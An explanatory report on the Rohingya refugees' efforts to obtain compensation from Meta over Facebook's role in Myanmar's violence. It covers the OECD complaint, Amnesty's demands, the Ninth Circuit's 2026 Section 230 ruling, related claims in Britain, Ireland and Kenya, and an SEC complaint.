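On 29 July 2020, seven Rohingya youth groups in the camps of Cox's Bazar wrote to Facebook's director of human rights to ask about a remedy. After a phone call, they proposed that Facebook pay $1 million for an education project in which a Bangladeshi academic institution would train Rohingya teachers. Facebook refused on 10 February 2021, replying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". It added that the projects it supported were usually more closely linked to its products, internet literacy or digital skills.

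Amnesty objects that the groups had asked for compensation, not charity, and that Meta's answer did not address whether it owed them anything. If Meta had contributed to the abuses, Amnesty argues, whether a school project suited its usual partnerships was irrelevant. Meta could also afford the sum, since its operating profit in 2021 was $46.7 billion, or about $1 million every eleven minutes. The UN estimated that education for the Rohingya refugees would cost $70.5 million in 2022, and donors had provided only 1.6 per cent of that when Amnesty published its report.

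The refugees tried again in November 2021, asking for scholarships and pay for volunteer teachers. On 9 December, 16 Rohingya filed a complaint under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises with the help of Victim Advocates International, an organisation that supports survivors of international crimes. Governments that have signed up to the Guidelines run contact points, which can mediate between a company and its critics but cannot order the company to pay. The complainants went to the Irish contact point because Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for its operations outside the United States and Canada.

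According to OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that follows such cases, the refugees accused Facebook of failing to assess its risks in Myanmar, contributing to the abuses, lacking an adequate human rights policy and refusing a remedy. They hoped mediation would bring money for schools sooner than a lawsuit. One of them, Umme Salma, was a 13-year-old schoolgirl in 2017. By August 2024 she was studying at a college in Canada, according to Amnesty International's *Seven years later, the Rohingya people are still suffering* (2024).

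Ireland transferred the complaint to the US contact point on 1 June 2022 and kept a supporting role. There is no published outcome. In November 2025, the entry in the OECD's complaints database, *An NGO & a social media company*, still gave the status as "In progress", almost four years after the filing. Contact points are supposed to aim to finish within about a year.

### What Amnesty wants

Meta cannot make full restitution because it cannot return the Rohingya to their villages or restore their citizenship. Amnesty asks the company to compensate them for physical and mental harm and for lost education and earnings, but does not put a figure on the losses. It also asks Meta to support medical, psychological and legal help, apologise directly, and fund the education project in full. Amnesty argues that neither funding the project nor a court payment would alone settle everything Meta owes.

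The remaining demands are meant to prevent a repeat. Amnesty wants Meta to stop using invasive tracking for advertising, limit resharing, message forwarding and group sizes, and let independent researchers examine its algorithms. It also wants Meta to stop personalising feeds from users' profiles unless they opt in. In the American experiment, a chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, which is a reason for caution about the demand on personalised feeds, though not about limits on resharing. Amnesty also urged Meta to keep CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders follow which posts were spreading. Meta shut it down in August 2024 and now offers researchers a different, more restricted service.

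Amnesty wants governments to ban advertising based on invasive tracking and to make human rights assessments a legal duty. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 partly meets Amnesty's demands by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Users have to select that feed themselves, but Amnesty wants it to be the default.

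### Meta's answers

Amnesty wrote to Meta on 20 May 2022 to ask when it had learned that its algorithms could promote hatred, whether it had assessed the human rights risks in Myanmar between 2011 and 2017, and what it had done about them. Meta replied on 31 May that its investments in Myanmar since 2017 were "significant" but that it could not discuss the earlier period because of ongoing litigation. Amnesty sent Meta its main allegations in June, and the company declined to comment.

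Defendants commonly stay silent while a case is pending, so Meta's reply is not evidence that the allegations are true. But it is hard to reconcile with the Guiding Principles, under which companies should be able to show how they deal with such risks.

When Amnesty published its report in September 2022, Rafael Frankel, a Meta policy director for the Asia-Pacific region, said that the company supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military accountable. He said Meta had voluntarily given data to the UN's investigative mechanism and to The Gambia, and was taking part in the OECD complaint process. He added that feedback from local organisations and the UN Mission guided Meta's safety work in Myanmar. In the statement as news organisations quoted it, he did not respond to the argument about the algorithms.

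Meta defends itself mainly by pointing to what it has done since 2018. After the military coup of February 2021, it banned the armed forces and the state and media bodies they controlled, according to Meta (2023). In December 2021 it extended the ban to the accounts of military-controlled businesses. It also described a dedicated team of Burmese speakers and its work against networks that tried to manipulate public debate. By late 2018 it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It reported that in the third quarter of that year its own systems found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017.

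Activists from Myanmar told Amnesty that moderation and contact with local groups had indeed improved. Meta's help for investigators had limits. It specified in 2023 that it had given The Gambia "public information", and it had fought in court against The Gambia's request for deleted posts.

### Since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta changed its approach to moderation. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its worldwide rules on hateful conduct, though it kept the ban on comparing people to animals because of their religion or ethnicity. It also decided to focus its automated searches on illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. For less serious violations, it would usually wait for someone to report a post before acting.

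Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the old system had removed too much harmless speech. He estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would now catch "less bad stuff".

Wrongful removals are harmful, and human rights law protects much offensive speech. But waiting for reports is a poor safeguard in a place like Myanmar, where Rohingya users and UN investigators had reported posts without success. Amnesty argued in February 2025 that the new policies increased the risk of Meta contributing to mass violence again. In their 23 January complaint to the securities regulator, Amnesty and its partners had already accused the company of continuing to play down the harm its recommendation systems can do.

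Meta does not reject the general standard Amnesty applies. It adopted a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles in March 2021, and its latest annual human rights report (Meta, 2026) includes a section on transparency and remedy. However, the company is not known to have paid for the education project, compensated the refugees or apologised to them directly.

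## What has become of the Rohingya's legal claims against Meta?

No court has ordered Meta to compensate the Rohingya, and none has examined evidence on whether Facebook's algorithms contributed to the violence. The claim that has advanced furthest, a class action in California, failed before either side had to prove anything.

### The class action in California

In December 2021, a Rohingya refugee known as Jane Doe 1 sued Meta in a California state court for at least $150 billion. She hoped to represent all Rohingya who had left Myanmar since June 2012 and settled in the United States as refugees or asylum seekers. She had fled after the military detained her father, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. A second woman, Jane Doe 2, joined the suit later.

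Jane Doe 1 fled after the events of 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online. The evidence about Facebook mostly concerns 2014 to 2017, so she would have had trouble linking her own losses to the platform even without Meta's legal defences.

The plaintiffs claimed that Facebook was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent. Meta moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it. They added claims of negligent design and of aiding wrongs committed by others. She then dismissed the amended complaint for good because the plaintiffs had sued after a two-year time limit expired.

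California can start the limitations period later for people who had no reason to suspect what had caused their injury. But the UN Fact-Finding Mission and BSR had both published their findings on Facebook in 2018, three years before the suit. Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures revealed much more about the algorithms, though the period normally starts once a claimant has grounds for suspicion, even without full evidence.

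### Why the appeals court ruled for Meta

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026, but for a different reason. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a three-judge panel held unanimously that Section 230, a US law of 1996, barred the claims. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The judges did not say whether the claims were also too late. Because the case was at such an early stage, they had to assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations were true, so they did not decide whether Facebook did what it is accused of.

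The plaintiffs had argued that the court should apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. When two countries' laws differ, California courts ask whether each country has a real interest in having its own law applied and, if so, whose interest would be harmed more. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, found the American interest clear because Congress had passed Section 230 to help the internet grow. The evidence for Myanmar's interest was weak, and the plaintiffs' own expert could not find any case there about a social media company. Of the two statutes they cited, one dealt with electronic signatures and data storage, and the other with people who use telecommunications to threaten, defame or blackmail others.

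The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting people from attacks and misinformation on Facebook, but held that the country's law reflected too little of that interest. This reasoning disadvantages people persecuted by their own state. Myanmar's military was running hate campaigns on Facebook, so the authorities had little reason to pass laws that would make the platform liable for the harm.

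Meta also argued that a state's rules could never replace a federal law with a foreign one. The panel did not decide that question, so future plaintiffs can still ask a court to apply foreign law instead, as internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* points out.

#### Why recommending posts counts as publishing

The plaintiffs described their case as one about product design. They said Facebook rewarded users for extreme posts with likes, shares and comments, amplified those posts, and did not let people report them in Burmese. The Ninth Circuit judged each claim by what it would have required Meta to do, not by how the plaintiffs described it. A claim treated Meta as a publisher if it would have required the company to handle other people's posts differently.

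The judges contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which their court had allowed a design claim in 2021. The plaintiffs in *Lemmon* said a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged young people to drive dangerously. That harm did not depend on anyone reading a post, whereas the alleged harm in the Rohingya case came from what other users had written.

The court had also decided in 2019, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, that recommending content is part of publishing it. That case concerned a website that suggested discussion groups to its users, one of whom died after buying drugs through it. To avoid this precedent, the plaintiffs cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' selection and ordering of posts as their own expression. They argued that if the ranking was Meta's own message, Section 230 did not cover it. The panel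 considered itself bound by *Dyroff*.

The complaint about reporting in Burmese might have had better prospects. In 2025 the same court had let a claim about Twitter's reporting system go ahead, because requiring a company to provide a working system did not necessarily mean treating it as a publisher. But the Rohingya's lawyers mentioned the point only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the judges held that they had forfeited it. The evidence that Facebook handled reports from Myanmar badly is much firmer than the evidence about its algorithms.

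#### Why the algorithm was not a "material contribution"

A company loses Section 230 protection if it helps create the unlawful content. To illustrate the plaintiffs' theory, Nelson imagined a user who posts a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more reactions, so more people see it, and the user learns to post conspiracy stories instead of recipes.

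The judges held that even if all this happened, Meta had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful. Facebook gave users an empty box to write in and did not tell them what to write. The complaint did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts that attracted the same engagement, or that Meta had picked out violent people to write them.

Under this test, it does not matter how much the algorithm increased the audience for hatred, as long as the algorithm responded only to engagement. The UN Guiding Principles, which Amnesty relies on, set a less demanding test.

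### The judges' doubts about their own precedents

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, agreed that precedent decided the case but argued that the precedent was wrong. Without it, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the claims. In her view, publishing means deciding whether to print, change or withdraw something, while a platform that recommends posts to people acts more like "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" and sends a message of its own.

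Berzon relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a different federal appeals court had already taken this view. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge" that encouraged viewers to choke themselves. The court in that case held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's suit. Berzon urged her own court to reconsider its position en banc, before a larger panel that can overturn precedent.

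Nelson wrote separately that the court had turned Section 230 into "an all-purpose liability shield". He too wanted a larger panel to revisit the doctrine, but not in this case. He thought the plaintiffs' claims would probably fail anyway, because he doubted that Facebook was legally a product. He also described the algorithm at issue as a primitive one from 2009 that was not tailored to individual users.

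That description does not fit the 2017 feed, which ranked posts by predicting each user's reactions. Berzon noted that the complaint itself alleged that recommendations were based on users' interests. But the complaint also focused on the system introduced in 2009, which made Nelson's reading easier to reach.

The plaintiffs argued that the algorithm promoted whatever provoked people, without any preference for hatred of the Rohingya. This created a further difficulty by making the algorithm look neutral under the existing precedents. The argument could also hurt them under the newer approach, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *Moody* that the Supreme Court had not decided whether an algorithm that merely maximises engagement expresses anything.

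#### Goldman's objections

In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, defends the result but criticizes the judges' separate opinions. He argues that publishers have always promoted some material over the rest, and that book publishers, for example, do not leave their books in a warehouse. If Section 230 did not cover promotion, he says, it would protect little more than file storage. He adds that *Moody* never mentioned Section 230, and that arranging other people's posts does not make them the platform's own.

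The comparison with traditional publishers is a good answer to Berzon's definition of publishing. It helps less in deciding whether the protection is fair, because a traditional publisher can be sued over a defamatory book it promotes.

Goldman also accuses the panel of going out of its way to rule on Section 230 when the lower court had ruled only on the time limit. He says the panel asked for extra briefs on Section 230. However, according to the opinion, Meta had raised the defence in the lower court and again in its answering brief. Appeals courts may also uphold a decision on grounds the lower court did not use.

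His most damaging point for the plaintiffs is that the panel never said Gonzalez Rogers was wrong about the time limit, so her ruling would keep their case from going to trial even without Section 230.

### The request for a rehearing

In May 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. According to MediaPost, their lawyers argued that Section 230 should not protect platforms that recommend "dangerous third-party content to susceptible users", and said the case was a good one for settling the law's scope. The court told Meta to respond by 2 June. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported that Meta opposed the request, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its interpretation.

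No decision on the request is publicly known, and no appeal to the Supreme Court has been reported. The disagreement with the *TikTok* ruling gives the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question eventually, but the Court avoided the issue in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. The Rohingya's case is also an awkward one to choose, because whether the claims were filed in time is unresolved.

### Why American child-safety claims went further

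Gonzalez Rogers is also handling a large group of suits that accuse Meta and other companies of designing their platforms to addict children. She held that Section 230 barred some of these claims but not others, as EPIC, a privacy organisation, explains. Meta and TikTok appealed, but on 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals as premature. The court wrote that Section 230 was "a defense to liability", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026), so companies could not use it to appeal before a final judgment. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that companies will now have to fight long and expensive cases over user speech before they can get those cases dismissed.

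*The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court let about 2,400 suits proceed without deciding how far Section 230 covers design. Four states were due to begin a trial against Meta on 18 August, seeking $1.4 trillion. Meta settled that month. *Google, Meta appeal for youth social media addiction case denied* (The News International, 2026) reports that a jury in a separate California state court case had already found Meta and Google liable for designing platforms that harm young people, and that the judge refused them a new trial in June.

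The addiction claims differ legally from the Rohingya's in how the harm comes about. A child can lose sleep to endless scrolling and constant notifications whatever the posts are about, so the addiction claims are closer to the claim over Snapchat's filter. The Rohingya's claim depends on the hateful posts. But the two kinds of claim overlap, because the Rohingya's complaint also included notifications and likes among the "social rewards" it described. Goldman thinks the ruling against the Rohingya casts doubt on the decisions that let the addiction claims proceed.

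### Claims in Britain, Ireland and Kenya

On 6 December 2021, lawyers in Britain sent Facebook a letter giving notice of a claim alongside the American one. The Guardian reported that they were acting for Rohingya in the UK and in refugee camps in Bangladesh, and expected to go to the High Court the following year. The lawyers alleged that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hate speech, that the company had not invested enough in local moderators and fact-checkers, and that it had failed to remove dangerous posts and accounts despite warnings. Such a letter does not start a court case, and there is no public report that the lawyers later issued proceedings or that a British court has heard the claim.

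Rohingya claimants have gone further in Ireland, bringing 17 actions in the High Court. The role of Meta's Irish subsidiary makes Ireland an obvious venue, as it did for the refugees' OECD complaint. No hearing or judgment in these actions has been reported either.

Section 230 does not apply in either country. European Union law and the similar rule Britain kept after leaving the EU protect a company that stores users' posts only while it does not know the posts are illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove them. The repeated warnings and ignored reports from Myanmar would therefore matter more than they did in California. But general warnings may not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a platform does not acquire specific knowledge of illegal material merely by recommending videos automatically.

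The claimants would also face some familiar problems in Irish and British courts, which usually apply the law of the country where the injury occurred, including its time limits. That country would normally be Myanmar, and the American judges found that it had almost no law on social media companies. Under European law, claimants would still have to show that Facebook's conduct caused their injuries.

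A case in Kenya over the war in northern Ethiopia has made more progress. Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022 with the researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Gunmen had killed Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, in November 2021, after Facebook posts identified and threatened him. The petitioners want a restitution fund of about $1.6 billion and changes to Facebook's algorithms. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled, over Meta's objection, that it could hear the case.

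The petitioners rely on Kenya's constitution, which can bind private companies as well as the state, and on the fact that moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from Ethiopia. Meareg's claim also has a factual advantage over the Rohingya's, because he can point to specific posts about one man and sued just over a year after the killing. The 2025 ruling did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the killing.

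### The Gambia's request for Facebook's records

Even a state can struggle to get evidence from Facebook, as The Gambia found when it sought records for its genocide case against Myanmar. It used an American law that lets courts order companies to provide evidence for foreign proceedings. Facebook agreed to hand over some records but refused to disclose the contents of private accounts, citing the Stored Communications Act, which limits what online services may disclose about their users' communications.

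The dispute was about posts and messages that Facebook had deleted in 2018 but still kept. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Judge Faruqui had ordered their disclosure because he thought the Act allowed disclosure of deleted material. Judge James Boasberg overturned that part of the order. The law firm Sidley explains that he decided the Act protected the private messages because they were still in "electronic storage".

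In *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that The Gambia believed the deleted accounts held critical evidence of Myanmar officials' guilt. The accounts might have shown who ran the military's covert pages and what those people were told to post. They would have been less useful for a claim against Meta, which depends more on how the company ranked posts and what its staff knew. The Stored Communications Act protects users' communications, not a company's own research, so the Rohingya could have sought that research in their American suit, but the suit never reached the stage at which each side must disclose evidence.

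### The complaint to the securities regulator

The complaint that Amnesty, the Open Society Justice Initiative and Victim Advocates International sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in January 2025 avoids some of these obstacles. The complaint concerns Meta's own statements to investors, so Section 230 does not bar it. The SEC would have to show that those statements were misleading and that the truth would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but it would not have to prove that Facebook caused any violence.

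The SEC complaint also faces a time limit. The agency generally has five years to seek fines, so it would probably need to rely on the complaint's more recent allegations rather than Meta's denials in 2016 and 2017 that its algorithms caused polarisation. Any money recovered would normally go to investors or the US Treasury, though whistleblowers can receive a share of large penalties. A successful case could make internal documents public, but it would not compensate the refugees. The SEC has not announced any action.
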